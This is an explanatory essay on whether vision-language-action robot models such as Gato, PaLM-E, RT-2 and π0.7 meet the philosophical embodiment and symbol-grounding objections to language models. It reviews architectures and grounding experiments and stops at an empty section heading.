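# Multimodal and robotic foundation models as a test of the embodiment objection

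## What does the embodiment objection claim, and what would count against it?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. ChatGPT and its rivals run on such models. In its pure form, an LLM's only input is text, so it has never seen, heard or touched anything. The embodiment objection holds that a system without senses or a body cannot understand what it writes, cannot be generally intelligent, or cannot be conscious. Critics differ over which of these they mean, and some move from one claim to another.

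The dispute over whether thought needs the senses is much older than computers. Aristotle held that the soul never thinks without an image, and Hume derived simple ideas from sense impressions, while Plato and Descartes believed in thought that needs no senses. Since 2022 the dispute has also involved engineering, because laboratories have connected language models to cameras and robot arms. If language models are limited because they lack a body, it seems that researchers can supply one and see what changes. Whether that is a fair test depends on what the models are supposed to lack, and the objection's defenders disagree about that.

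### The argument in premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, gives one version of the argument behind much of this criticism:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

A robot model bears on premise 1 but does not show it to be false, since a pure language model still has no camera even if a different system has one. The argument just does not apply to the robot model. Premise 2, that all thought needs senses, is unaffected because the robot has senses. Refuting that premise would require a thinker that has never had any. And since the premise states a necessary condition for thought, not a sufficient one, meeting it removes only one reason for denying that the robot thinks.

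People can also disagree about what counts as a sense. Chalmers associates the senses with several things, namely input from the outside world, a certain rich kind of experience, and an analog (picture-like) form of representation. For his argument, any one of these is enough. A robot's camera feed is clearly input, but whether any experience accompanies it is an open question. A critic who thinks a sense requires experience will deny that the robot escapes the embodiment objection.

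### All thought, or only some

Premise 2 is a claim about all thought, which makes it much stronger than most of the evidence offered for it. Chalmers distinguishes a strong embodied mind thesis, that all thinking consists partly in processes involving the body, from a weak one, that some thinking does. He draws the same distinction for motor action and for sensory experience. The weak theses are easy to believe. It is plausible that nobody fully has the concept *red* without having seen red, but much less plausible that the concept *two* is partly made up of a colour, a sound or a feel.

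Understanding the word "cup" may depend partly on having a body. Knowing what a cup looks like, and how a full one feels in the hand, may well require eyes and hands, but knowing that a cup is a container, that it holds less than a bucket, and that two cups and two cups make four cups does not obviously require either. The weak thesis implies that a system that has only read about cups could think about them with some gaps, while the strong thesis implies that it could not think about cups or the number four at all.

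Only the strong thesis implies that language models do not think at all. Chalmers thinks recent psychology favours the weak thesis. People seem to use some representations tied to a particular sense and others tied to none, and in abstract domains such as mathematics the evidence favours the second kind. Evidence about humans would not settle the question for machines. Even Lawrence Barsalou, a leading defender of the view that human concepts are entirely sensory, allows that an AI system might have concepts that are not.

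Robots can provide evidence about the weak thesis, although they cannot refute the strong one, for the reason already given. If training with a camera and an arm made a model better at using the word "cup" in ways that more text did not, that would support the claim that this part of thought depends on the body. If a text-only model did just as well, that would count against the weak thesis, at least for anything that shows up in performance.

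### Connecting the word to the thing

Most recent critics start from the symbol grounding problem, which asks how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated it with someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry would lead to more entries, and the learner would never find out what any of them is about. The symbols have meaning for a reader who already knows the language, but that meaning is in the reader's head. Harnad added in a footnote that the entire body of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. An LLM learns in roughly this way, from a large body of text.

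Applying the argument to LLMs takes some care, though. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, Harnad aimed it at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought the problem solvable. LLMs are neural networks, which are not symbol systems by Harnad's definition. In 1990 he even proposed using such networks to connect names to things. Harnad (1995) mostly resolved this mismatch in *Grounding Symbolic Capacity in Robotic Capacity*. He argued that a network tested only through written conversation faces the same objection as a symbolic program, because a symbolic program could simulate it. On this reading, the objection applies because the system's input and output are text, whatever its internal design.

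In Harnad's own solution, a system first needs internal copies of what cups project onto its sensors, so that it can tell one cup from another. It then needs a learned filter that keeps only the features separating cups from bowls, vases and anything else it might confuse with them. A name attached to that filter is grounded, and descriptions built from grounded names inherit the grounding. In Harnad's example, someone who knows horses and stripes could recognise a zebra at first sight from the words "striped horse". In the same way, a system that had grounded "cup" and "stem" could recognise its first goblet from the words "cup with a stem".

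Harnad says a camera alone is not enough, because the image in it no more means the object than any other uninterpreted picture does. He also criticises theorists who treat the senses as peripherals to plug in later. He requires a system to sort, handle, name, describe and talk about the things its words refer to so well that nobody could tell its performance from a person's. He calls this the Total Turing Test, after Alan Turing's test by written conversation. He holds that performance on toy problems shows nothing, so recognising twenty cups on a laboratory table would not be evidence that a robot could pass.

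The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller ask for much less. *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) defines meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. They argue that a system trained only on expressions has no signal from which to learn the intents. They imagine a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islanders and learns to imitate one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can answer only with praise that worked before, because it has no idea what coconuts or ropes are.

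Bender and Koller concede that if the text comes with data that ground it, such as photographs, a system could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. One of their tests is to answer a question about a picture, such as how many dogs in it are jumping. Their argument therefore does not apply to a network that learned from captioned photographs of cups and can say how many cups are on the table, even if it has no arm. They also stress that children learn words by attending to things together with other people, and captioned photographs contain little of that.

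The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy set a bar between these two. In *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020), they argue that understanding a word lets a person describe a scene, follow an instruction, make sense of a new combination of words, revise a belief when told something, and choose words to express a wish or a plan. Associating the word with a visual pattern covers little of this. They showed photographs of animals sheltering from the rain under leaves and flowers to an image classifier that had recognised ordinary umbrellas perfectly. The label "umbrella" had a median rank of 181st out of 1,000. That network is primitive by present standards, so its failure is weak evidence about current models, but the test is good and easy to adapt. For example, someone who understands "cup" can see that half a coconut shell will serve as one.

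Lake and Murphy also do not think that a body would be enough by itself. They cite an experiment in which a simulated agent learned to walk to targets in every direction except south-west. It never reached targets to the south-west, although it could walk south or west. It had learned a set of routes rather than a general meaning of "move". To show that it had learned more than this about "cup", a robot would have to handle cups, requests and combinations that were not in its training. Lake and Murphy write that if a system with perception and motor control can follow instructions and give descriptions, it will have earned the charity that people extend to one another when they assume that a speaker knows what the words mean.

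An engineered robot could in principle meet any of these demands, and Harnad offered his as a research programme. The exception is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, which Harnad took as a starting point. In it, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) notes that, on Searle's view, the whole arrangement would still not understand Chinese if it had cameras and microphones. His objection is to computation as such, so it would apply to a robot as much as to a chatbot.

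### Being able to pick it up

In the 2022 essay *AI and the limits of language*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that language is a narrow format for knowledge, good for stating facts about objects but poor for conveying irregular shapes or the movements needed to surf a wave. They conclude that a system that learns only from language gets a shallow understanding of everything. Some of their examples are out of date. They describe models that can explain long division but cannot do it, and that remember about a paragraph of a conversation. Current models have outgrown both limits, but the point about surfing does not depend on these examples.

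Hubert Dreyfus had been making a related criticism since 1972, drawing on Martin Heidegger's philosophy. Chalmers summarises it as centring on the embodied know-how that disembodied AI lacks. For example, someone reaching for a cup opens their fingers to about the right width on the way, and tightens their grip if the cup is fuller than it looked, without consulting a list of facts about cups.

To meet this version of the objection, a robot would have to pick up unfamiliar cups, full or empty, from untidy tables, and recover when one slips. That is hard engineering, but it doesn't require a biological body. Browning and LeCun consider neural networks especially good at learning such context-sensitive skills, so they object to what language models learn from rather than to machines in general.

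A robot's skill may not belong to the part of it that uses language. Suppose a language model produces the words "pick up the cup" and a separately built controller does the grasping. The robot as a whole has some know-how, but the part that uses the word "cup" is unchanged. For a robot to count as evidence against Dreyfus's objection to language models, the skill and the word have to be connected inside the system, so that learning to grasp cups changes what the system can do with "cup", or the other way round. Harnad left motor skill out of his 1990 account and suspected that large parts of motor skill are not cognitive at all.

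### Having a reason to want one

A robot that fetches a cup on request does not want a cup. Lake and Murphy touch on this when they say that people choose words based on their own desires and plans, whereas chat systems react to what the user has just typed. The point is fundamental to enactivism, the view that cognition consists in a living being's active dealings with its surroundings. Things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive. A cup of water, for example, is worth having to an animal that will die without water. Enactivists hold that meaning begins with things mattering in this way, so nothing has meaning for a machine that has no stake in anything.

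*How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) helps to separate this demand from the earlier ones. It holds that sensors and motors can causally link a robot's symbols to physical things, but it sees a wider problem in how symbols could be about something, and have meaning within the agent, without depending on human interpreters for that meaning. For example, a robot's symbol "cup" may be reliably linked to cups even though the robot has no use for a cup.

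Whether an engineered robot could have such a use depends on how one reads "need". On a loose reading, a need is a condition that a system must keep within bounds and that guides what it does. A robot that has to refill its own cooling water, and looks for a cup because the tank is low, has something close to a reason of its own. A critic will say that the robot's designers gave it this need, but evolution gave us thirst. The critic will also say that nothing is lost from the robot's side if it overheats. This objection is harder to answer, because it seems to presuppose a point of view from which something could be lost.

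On a strict reading, the need must belong to a living thing, so no robot made of motors and chips can qualify, however it behaves. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers, 2023) mentions two views of consciousness that have this form, the idea that it requires carbon-based biology and Ned Block's suggestion that it requires a kind of electrochemical processing that silicon lacks. Chalmers rejects such views as biological chauvinism. Robot experiments are not evidence for or against them, so one can only argue about their premise.

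### Understanding, general intelligence and consciousness

Passing one of these tests would still leave open whether the objection was wrong about understanding or about general intelligence. Suppose a robot is asked for "something for my tea", passes over the vase and brings a cup. By Bender and Koller's definition, this is evidence of understanding, since the robot recovered the speaker's intent from the words. It is weak evidence of general intelligence, which depends on how wide a range of tasks a system can handle. Conversely, a text-only system might handle a very wide range of tasks and still fail to recover what people mean by some of their words.

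Harnad wrote that grounding is a problem for those who want to model the mind, not for AI in general. If ungrounded symbols produced all the intelligent performance anyone was after, he argued, there would be no reason to demand that they have meanings of their own. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) disagrees and counts grounding among the constraints on general intelligence. The constraint as stated there is about meaning, and it allows that an ungrounded system can produce output that looks appropriate. It limits what such a system can do only if we add that the output will fail to look appropriate somewhere. Bender and Koller add this when they say that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. So do Browning and LeCun, who say that training on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. LeCun still argued in April 2026 that human-like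 intelligence needs a different approach, as Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports. These are predictions about performance, and a text-only model could prove them wrong without a robot.

Consciousness is a separate matter. Chalmers uses the word to mean subjective experience, and uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for sophisticated goal-directed behaviour. Most researchers think cats and mice are conscious, so consciousness does not require human-level intelligence. Harnad conceded that even his Total Turing Test could not guarantee what he called subjective meaning. A robot might find the red cup, describe it, carry it without spilling and even need what is in it, but we still wouldn't know whether the red looks like anything to the robot.

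## How do Gato, PaLM-E, RT-2 and later models control a robot?

The way engineers join a robot's motor skills to the words it uses determines whether the two are connected at all, and the early designs differ considerably.

### Gato puts everything in one sequence

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single neural network, Gato, on 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captioning, chat and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Gato has 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers kept it that small so it could control a robot in real time.

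One network can do all this because Reed and colleagues turned every kind of data into tokens. A token in Gato can represent a piece of a word, a patch of an image, a button press or the torque of a motor. Text tokens are numbered from 0 to 31,999. Images enter as sequences of patches, each 16 pixels square. The software compresses continuous values, such as joint angles, into the range from −1 to 1, sorts them into 1,024 equal bins, and numbers the bins from 32,000 upwards. A moment of robot control becomes a sequence of tokens for the camera and the joints, followed by a separator and tokens for what the motors did.

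Training then works much as it does for an LLM. The network predicts each token from the ones before it, and training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l} m_l \,\log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1,\dots,s_{l-1})$$

where $s_l$ is the token at position $l$, $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and $m_l$ is 1 if the token is text or an action and 0 otherwise. So Gato learned to predict words and actions, but not what its camera would show next. To run a robot, the software feeds in the current observation, Gato generates the action tokens one by one, the motors carry them out, and the cycle repeats. Roboticists call such a learned rule for choosing the next movement a policy.

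Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's score. Most of the experts were specialised programs, and Gato had learned to copy their recorded behaviour. One network could therefore imitate hundreds of specialists, though often well below their level.

Gato processes words and motor torques in the same network, but the words did little to direct the robot arm. Control data made up 85% of the training mix and pure text under 7%. In the control tests, Reed and colleagues by default prompted Gato with a recording of a successful demonstration of the task. Some simulated tasks also included written instructions. Still, when Gato stacks a red block on a blue one after a demonstration of exactly that, we learn very little about whether it understands the words "red" or "on".

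### PaLM-E writes plans for other programs

*PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) instead started with an already trained language model and added camera images as input. The largest version combines PaLM, Google's LLM with 540 billion parameters, with a vision network of 22 billion, for a total of 562 billion.

An LLM computes with vectors (long lists of numbers), one for each token of text. Driess and colleagues trained encoders that turn an image, or a list of the positions and sizes of objects, into vectors of the same length. They then placed these among the word vectors:

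$$x_i = \begin{cases}\gamma(w_i) & \text{if position } i \text{ holds a text token } w_i\\ \phi(O)_i & \text{if position } i \text{ holds part of an observation } O\end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the language model's table of word vectors and $\phi$ is the encoder. In a question such as "What happened between this picture and that one?", the two pictures take up places in the sentence, and the network processes them just as it processes words. In some versions, Driess and colleagues froze the language model, meaning that they kept its parameters fixed and trained only the encoder. The encoder then has to convert the camera's output into a form that a model trained on text can already use.

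PaLM-E outputs text, which is itself the answer when the task is to describe a scene. To move something, PaLM-E writes a short instruction, and a separate policy with a small repertoire of skills carries it out. PaLM-E then receives a new image and can revise its plan. No other mechanism filters its plans, so PaLM-E must infer from its training and its prompt which skills the robot has. In one demonstration, PaLM-E received a photograph of eggs, flour and sugar and a request for cake batter. Its plan went on to baking the cake and then to "eat", steps that might well come next in a recipe but are not much use to a robot.

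PaLM-E's language model receives input from the camera, which in Bender and Koller's view could be enough for it to learn some meaning. But the skill of grasping is in a separate program, so PaLM-E is little help in answering Dreyfus.

### RT-2 produces the movements itself

Later in 2023, *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues) did away with the separate controller. The researchers started from vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. They used a 12-billion-parameter version of PaLM-E and PaLI-X, with up to 55 billion parameters. They trained these further on robot recordings so that the output that had produced words would also produce movements. The result, which they called a vision-language-action model (VLA), needed no new parameters.

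RT-2 represents every movement as a string of eight numbers. In one example, the instruction is "I'm hungry", the plan is to pick a chocolate bar, and the movement is "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255".

| Numbers | What they set | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag for ending the task | Either on or off, so it has no bins |
| 128, 124, 136 | Displacement of the hand along the x, y and z axes | 0.4 mm, −2.7 mm and 6.6 mm, if the range is ±10 cm |
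| 121, 158, 111 | Rotation of the hand about the same axes | Below, above and below the middle of the range |
| 255 | Gripper | The top bin, so one end of its travel |

Each continuous value falls into one of 256 equal bins, numbered 0 to 255. If we assume a range of ±10 cm for illustration, each bin is 200/256, or about 0.78 mm, wide, and the middle of bin 136 is at −100 + 136.5 × 0.78125 ≈ 6.6 mm. The largest RT-2 model produced one to three action strings a second. At three a second, moving the hand 20 cm in 6.6 mm steps would take about ten seconds, although the format allows much larger steps.

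Brohan and colleagues took RT-2's action tokens from the language model's existing vocabulary. PaLI-X already had a token for each whole number up to 1,000, so the token for 136 in a line of text is also the token for a displacement of the robot's hand. In the PaLM-E version, they replaced the 256 least used tokens with action tokens. When the prompt is a robot task, the model can choose only action tokens. The team also kept web images and text in the training data so that the model would not forget what it had learned from them.

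In RT-2, the same parameters process the word "cup" and control the reaching. Learning about one can therefore change the other, but sharing parameters doesn't guarantee it. Brohan and colleagues report that the web data taught the robot new uses for the motions in its recordings but didn't teach it any new motions.

### From noise to a smooth movement

Movement tokens lose precision because the bins round off every value, and a large model is slow to generate them one after another. Many later VLAs therefore keep the VLM and attach a smaller module that produces continuous movements. Examples include π0.5 (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, and NVIDIA's GR00T models for humanoid robots, such as the recent GR00T N1.7.

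*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to π0.5 from the same company. The model combines a 4-billion-parameter VLM with an 860-million-parameter action module that draws on the VLM's internal activity. The module generates 50 steps of movement at once, or one second's worth on most of the robots used. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps and then switches to a new prediction.

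The method behind the action module is flow matching. During training, the software takes a recorded movement $a$, draws random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same shape, and blends them:

$$x_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

The network $v_\theta$ receives the blend, the value of $\tau$, the robot's observations $o$ and the instruction $\ell$. In its standard form, training adjusts the network so that it predicts the direction from the noise to the movement:

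$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_\tau,\tau,o,\ell) - (a-\varepsilon) \big\|^2$$

When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement to aim at. The module starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction, $x_{\tau+\delta} = x_\tau + \delta\, v_\theta$. π0.7 takes five steps, so $\delta$ is 1/5. Suppose a single value starts at −3.4 mm and the correct displacement is 6.6 mm. A network that predicts the direction perfectly outputs 10 mm each time, so the value moves 2 mm per step and reaches 6.6 mm after the fifth.

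Starting from random noise lets the model avoid averaging different ways of doing the same task. If half the recordings show a hand reaching a cup by going round the left of a vase and half show it going round the right, a network that learned the average would steer the hand into the vase. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to the left path and others to the right.

The added module brings back the question of where the skill is. In π0.7, training does not use the action module's errors to adjust the VLM, but the VLM still learns about movement because it trains on the same movements in tokenised form. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Meituan on a model for table-top work, describes a VLM that first learns to predict movement tokens. The developers then discard the token output, attach a new flow-matching module, and train both parts together,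 the VLM more slowly. In both models, the part that handles words has learned something about movement, but much of the fine control may be in the added module, and a follower of Dreyfus could fairly say that the know-how he had in mind is mostly there.

Ai and colleagues also found that words alone gave the robot too little information, a complaint much like the one Browning and LeCun made about language. Like π0.5, their system breaks a task such as cleaning the kitchen into smaller instructions such as "open the fridge door". That instruction doesn't specify how to grip the handle, so a separate image-generating model can supply a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

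### Whose experience the models learn from

Gato and RT-2 learned by imitation. Gato's control data came largely from specialised expert programs that had learned by trial and error, and Reed and colleagues kept only the runs that reached at least 80% of the expert's score. RT-2's robot data came from demonstrations recorded on 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. Each demonstration had a label such as "pick" or "open" and the name of an object. Neither model learned from the consequences of its own actions, so an enactivist has little reason to be impressed by them.

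A robot that learns by imitation also sees few examples of how to recover from mistakes such as dropping a cup, because good demonstrators rarely make them. Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 (2025) therefore also learned from its own attempts, through a method called RECAP. A second network is trained on successful and failed attempts to estimate how well an attempt is going. The software uses these estimates to find stretches of movement that turned out better than expected, and labels them as positive. The policy trains with these labels, and at run time the software steers it towards the kind of movement labelled positive. *Meituan-Robotics-0* includes a version of RECAP.

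*Meituan-Robotics-0* reports better results with a method that relies more on people. When the robot is about to fail, an operator stops it, returns it to an earlier position and demonstrates a better continuation. The policy learns from both the robot's attempt and the operator's correction. The paper reports a 70% success rate at plugging in an Ethernet cable, higher than RECAP achieved with the same recordings. However, there were only 30 trials, and the method still needed a person to identify mistakes.

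π0.7 gets some of the benefit of trial and error at second hand. Its training data include attempts that π\*0.6 made while learning, along with failures and clumsy demonstrations. Each comes with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of any mistakes. At run time the prompt asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. When Ai and colleagues added more and worse recordings of laundry folding, the model with these labels kept improving, while the one without them could get worse. With the labels, a single π0.7 matched the separately trained π\*0.6 models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes.

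Other developers get most of their data from people rather than robots. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a model whose pretraining (the first, broad stage of training) used over a million hours of first-person video of people, which the company compares to 170 years of waking life. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that learned first from over 100,000 hours of movement recorded without a robot, and then from robot data. Meituan's 15,060 hours of robot data come from 12 kinds of robot, and more than a quarter of those hours come from simulation.

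This is an odd sort of embodiment, because the models learn mostly from the actions of others, while a child learns about cups by handling them. The difference doesn't matter if the objection is only that language models lack data about seeing and moving. But if the objection is that concepts have to grow out of a system's own activity, most of this training is the wrong kind, and only methods like RECAP begin to supply training based on that activity.

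### How well they do in unfamiliar homes and on unfamiliar tasks

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They gave it sequences of three to six instructions for tidying, using furniture and wiping up spills, and it carried out clearly more of them than π0.5 did. Across their experiments, success rates were often above 90% for familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% for unfamiliar tasks or for familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot.

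π0.7 also folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, without any laundry data from those arms. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who controlled the arms remotely and had never folded shirts with them either. π0.7 changed its grip to suit the new arms.

Long unfamiliar tasks are harder. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 fails when it is only asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. A person has to talk it through the job, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". After Ai and colleagues trained a planning model on those instructions, the robot did about as well without the person. They acknowledge that they can't be sure which tasks are new, because the training data is so large that it may include similar actions under other names.

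Meituan's model succeeded 93.6% of the time on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated set of 50 two-armed tasks, after training on demonstrations of all 50. It averaged 15.73% on RoboDojo, another simulated test, which also covers memory, precision and unfamiliar instructions, and scored 3.83% on the part with open-ended instructions. The best of the 14 models compared on RoboDojo averaged about 35%, and the best score on open-ended instructions was about 23%. When an instruction was unfamiliar, Meituan's model sometimes fell back on a familiar action, such as grasping a box that it should have lined up with others.

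Progress is quick, though. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, controls a humanoid robot's whole body with one model, but Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that its dexterity still lagged. By November the company had a successor, and Parada (2026) presented it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as more dexterous and reliable.

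Robots with such models already do paid work. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader that fills dump trucks with nobody in the cab. It also describes the usual process, which is to collect demonstrations of the job, train the model on them, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. One customer needed four days of this process before its robot could smooth the edges of small metal parts. A person can usually learn such a job from a short explanation, so the range of tasks these models can do without new data is still narrow by the standard of general intelligence.

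## Does robot training ground the words these models use?

If learning to control a robot grounds a model's words, experiments should be able to detect the effect. The model might use language better than one trained only on text. A weaker effect would be that the words in an instruction direct the robot's arm to the right object, even in arrangements the model has not seen before. The evidence for this weaker effect is mixed. There is hardly any evidence for the stronger one, because most studies of transfer (improvement on one kind of task from training on another) have looked at how training on language and web images affects robot control, not at how robot training affects language use.

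### What PaLM-E's robots gained from the web

Only 8.9% of PaLM-E's main training mixture came from robots. More than half was a single collection of web images with text. To see what the robots gained from the rest of the data, Driess and colleagues had PaLM-E write plans for grasping and stacking blocks on a simulated tabletop. If an orange block is in the way of a green one, for example, the plan has to move the orange block first. The table shows success rates in per cent.

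| Comparison | Grasping | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained → pretrained language model, 320 examples per task | 45.0 → 55.9 | 46.1 → 49.7 |
| Untrained → pretrained language model, 96,000 training scenes | 97.2 → 97.6 | 95.5 → 96.0 |
| The same, tested on eight blocks instead of three to five | 24.6 → 91.3 | 6.7 → 89.3 |
| Camera input: this robot's data only → full mixture, 320 examples per task | 30.6 → 74.1 | 32.9 → 74.6 |

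In the top three rows, the model received a list of the blocks' positions and sizes instead of a picture. The pretrained language model was frozen, while the untrained one learned everything from blocks. The untrained model did well with plenty of data and a familiar number of blocks, but it mostly failed with eight blocks, where the frozen model performed almost as well as before. The frozen model's ability to go from five blocks to eight must have come largely from text, which fits Chalmers's claim that representations learned from text adapt easily to action. But a separate program did the grasping, and planning from a list of coordinates is the part of handling blocks that is easiest to put into words.

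The bottom row shows the largest gain on familiar numbers of blocks. Training on the full mixture more than doubled the success rate, although the robot still had only 320 examples of each task. The gain can't be attributed entirely to the web images, because the mixture also included data from two other robots.

### What the language model got in return

Driess and colleagues also compared PaLM-E with the PaLM models it started from on 21 standard language tests. On text generation, the smallest PaLM-E scored 87.3% lower than its original PaLM model, and the largest scored 3.9% lower. On language understanding, the smallest scored 15% lower and the largest 0.4% higher. In the versions with a frozen language model, these scores could not change because training left the language model as it was.

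These results don't show that a body does nothing for language, or harms it. Plain text made up 0.5% of the training mixture, so a small model could easily have lost some of its language ability. Most of the new material was captioned images, and no comparison separated their effect on language from that of the robot data. Most of the tests also had little to do with handling things. The most relevant was PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, on which the largest model rose from 83.9% to 84.9% and the smallest fell from 76.1% to 68.1%. The largest model's one-point gain could easily be noise.

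A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same text and images, then train one further on robot recordings and the other on an equal amount of extra text or video. Both would then answer written questions that experience with handling objects should help answer, such as whether a mug will tip over if someone hangs a wet cloth on its handle. If the robot-trained copy scored better, that would support the weak thesis. Neither the PaLM-E nor the RT-2 experiments included such a comparison.

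### New words, old movements

RT-2's results are impressive, but they also show language helping the robot. In about 6,000 trials, Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with several earlier systems that used the same robot recordings. On familiar tasks, it did no better than RT-1, a much smaller model that had not started from a VLM. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 35% and 32% for the next best systems.

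The gap was wider on tasks that needed knowledge from the web. Brohan and colleagues asked the robot to move a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift, or a banana to the sum of two plus one. The robot recordings contained no such tasks. The larger RT-2 succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 17% for RT-1. Size alone doesn't explain RT-2's advantage in unfamiliar settings. A 5-billion-parameter version trained from scratch on robot data succeeded in only 9% of trials in those settings, while the same network with web pretraining succeeded in 42%.

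The training did connect words to movement, because the robot moved its arm in response to the name "Taylor Swift" without ever having been trained on a movement labelled with that name. This resembles Harnad's zebra example, in that the robot combined things it had learned separately. But the recordings of robot movements taught it only how to reach. The link between the name and the face came from captioned pictures, which Bender and Koller already accept as a possible source of meaning.

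The lack of new motions shows in RT-2's failures. It did badly when it had to grasp an object by its handle, wipe with a towel or fold one. In one trial, a related model that had learned to push only blocks correctly identified a pen and pushed it, but the pen rolled off the table.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, audited 105 papers on language in robots and other embodied agents. They warn against reading too much into success rates, because a robot may improve by seeing better, training on more varied data or having a better action module. In one system they discuss, changing the action module but not the vision-language part substantially changed the success rate. They also argue that words are not better grounded just because they enter the computation close to the motor commands. So even though RT-2 uses shared parameters for language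 and action, researchers still need to test whether changing a word in the instruction changes how the arm moves.

### Changing the instruction

Several groups have tested this with LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks on which many VLAs score above 90%. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the instructions. A model called OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without them on a group of object-picking tasks, and only its performance on long tasks dropped significantly. The researchers then asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training task had been to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) likewise attributes the high scores largely to memorised routines.

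The scenes themselves explain much of this. If one arrangement of objects always goes with one task, the picture $o$ already determines the instruction $\ell$, and so

$$p(a \mid o, \ell) = p(a \mid o)$$

where $a$ is the movement to imitate. The instruction then adds nothing to the prediction, and training gives the network no reason to use it. *LangForce* (2026) reports a direct check on 24 simulated tasks with a humanoid robot's data. A model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, and one trained with them 47.8%. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes the same habit in several VLAs. Given a new instruction in a familiar scene, they often reached for the object from the training task.

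So a robot can score 95% on such a benchmark even if the word "soup" has no effect on what it does. Its training never required it to learn the word, so these tests do not show that it never could.

A word can also influence the arm without being connected to the right thing. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes tests with rearranged layouts, in which instructions identified the target either by position (top or bottom) or by colour (red or blue). NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 chose correctly every time when the instruction gave a position, but only 5% of the time when it gave a colour. Guessing would have produced 50%, so the model was plainly responding to "red", but it had learned the word as a signal to move down, wherever the red object was. The simulated walker that Lake and Murphy cite had similarly learned routes instead of a meaning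 for "move".

### Looking inside the action module

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the influence of words inside two more recent models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They sampled 10,000 steps from LIBERO recordings and altered the instructions in five ways:

- They replaced a word with a synonym.
- They replaced it with a more general word, as in "fruit" for "apple".
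- They reversed a direction, so that "left" became "right".
- They named an object that was not in the scene.
- They deleted the instruction.

To find out where a change has an effect, one can run the model on the altered instruction, replace the activity in one layer with the activity from the original run, and see how the error changes:

$$\text{effect}(k) = \mathcal{M}\big(h_k \leftarrow h_k^{\text{original}}\big) - \mathcal{M}\big(h_k^{\text{altered}}\big)$$

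Here $h_k$ is the activity in layer $k$, and $\mathcal{M}$ measures how far the model's prediction is from the one needed to reproduce the recorded movement. The exact method takes a separate run for every layer, so Wulff and Cangelosi used a faster approximation throughout and checked selected layers with the exact method.

Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to missing instructions, but little to the names of absent objects. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. For example, if the original instruction named a mug, changing "mug" to "violin" would have about as much effect as changing it to "cup". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the noun picks out an object in the picture.

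The strong reaction to directions is more encouraging, but Wulff and Cangelosi treat it cautiously because they compared every prediction with the original recording. This measures whether a word influenced the movement, not whether the model interpreted it correctly. A robot told "right" should depart from a recording made for "left" if it understands the word, but also if the change merely confuses it. Their fast method also agreed closely with the exact one for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09), so their layer-by-layer findings about π0.5 are much less reliable.

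Deleting the instruction disturbs these models internally, although Fei and colleagues found a robot that could work without one. The models differ, and Wulff and Cangelosi also point out that the two findings are compatible, because a network can respond to the words and still recover most of the right behaviour from visual input.

### What movement adds to a verb

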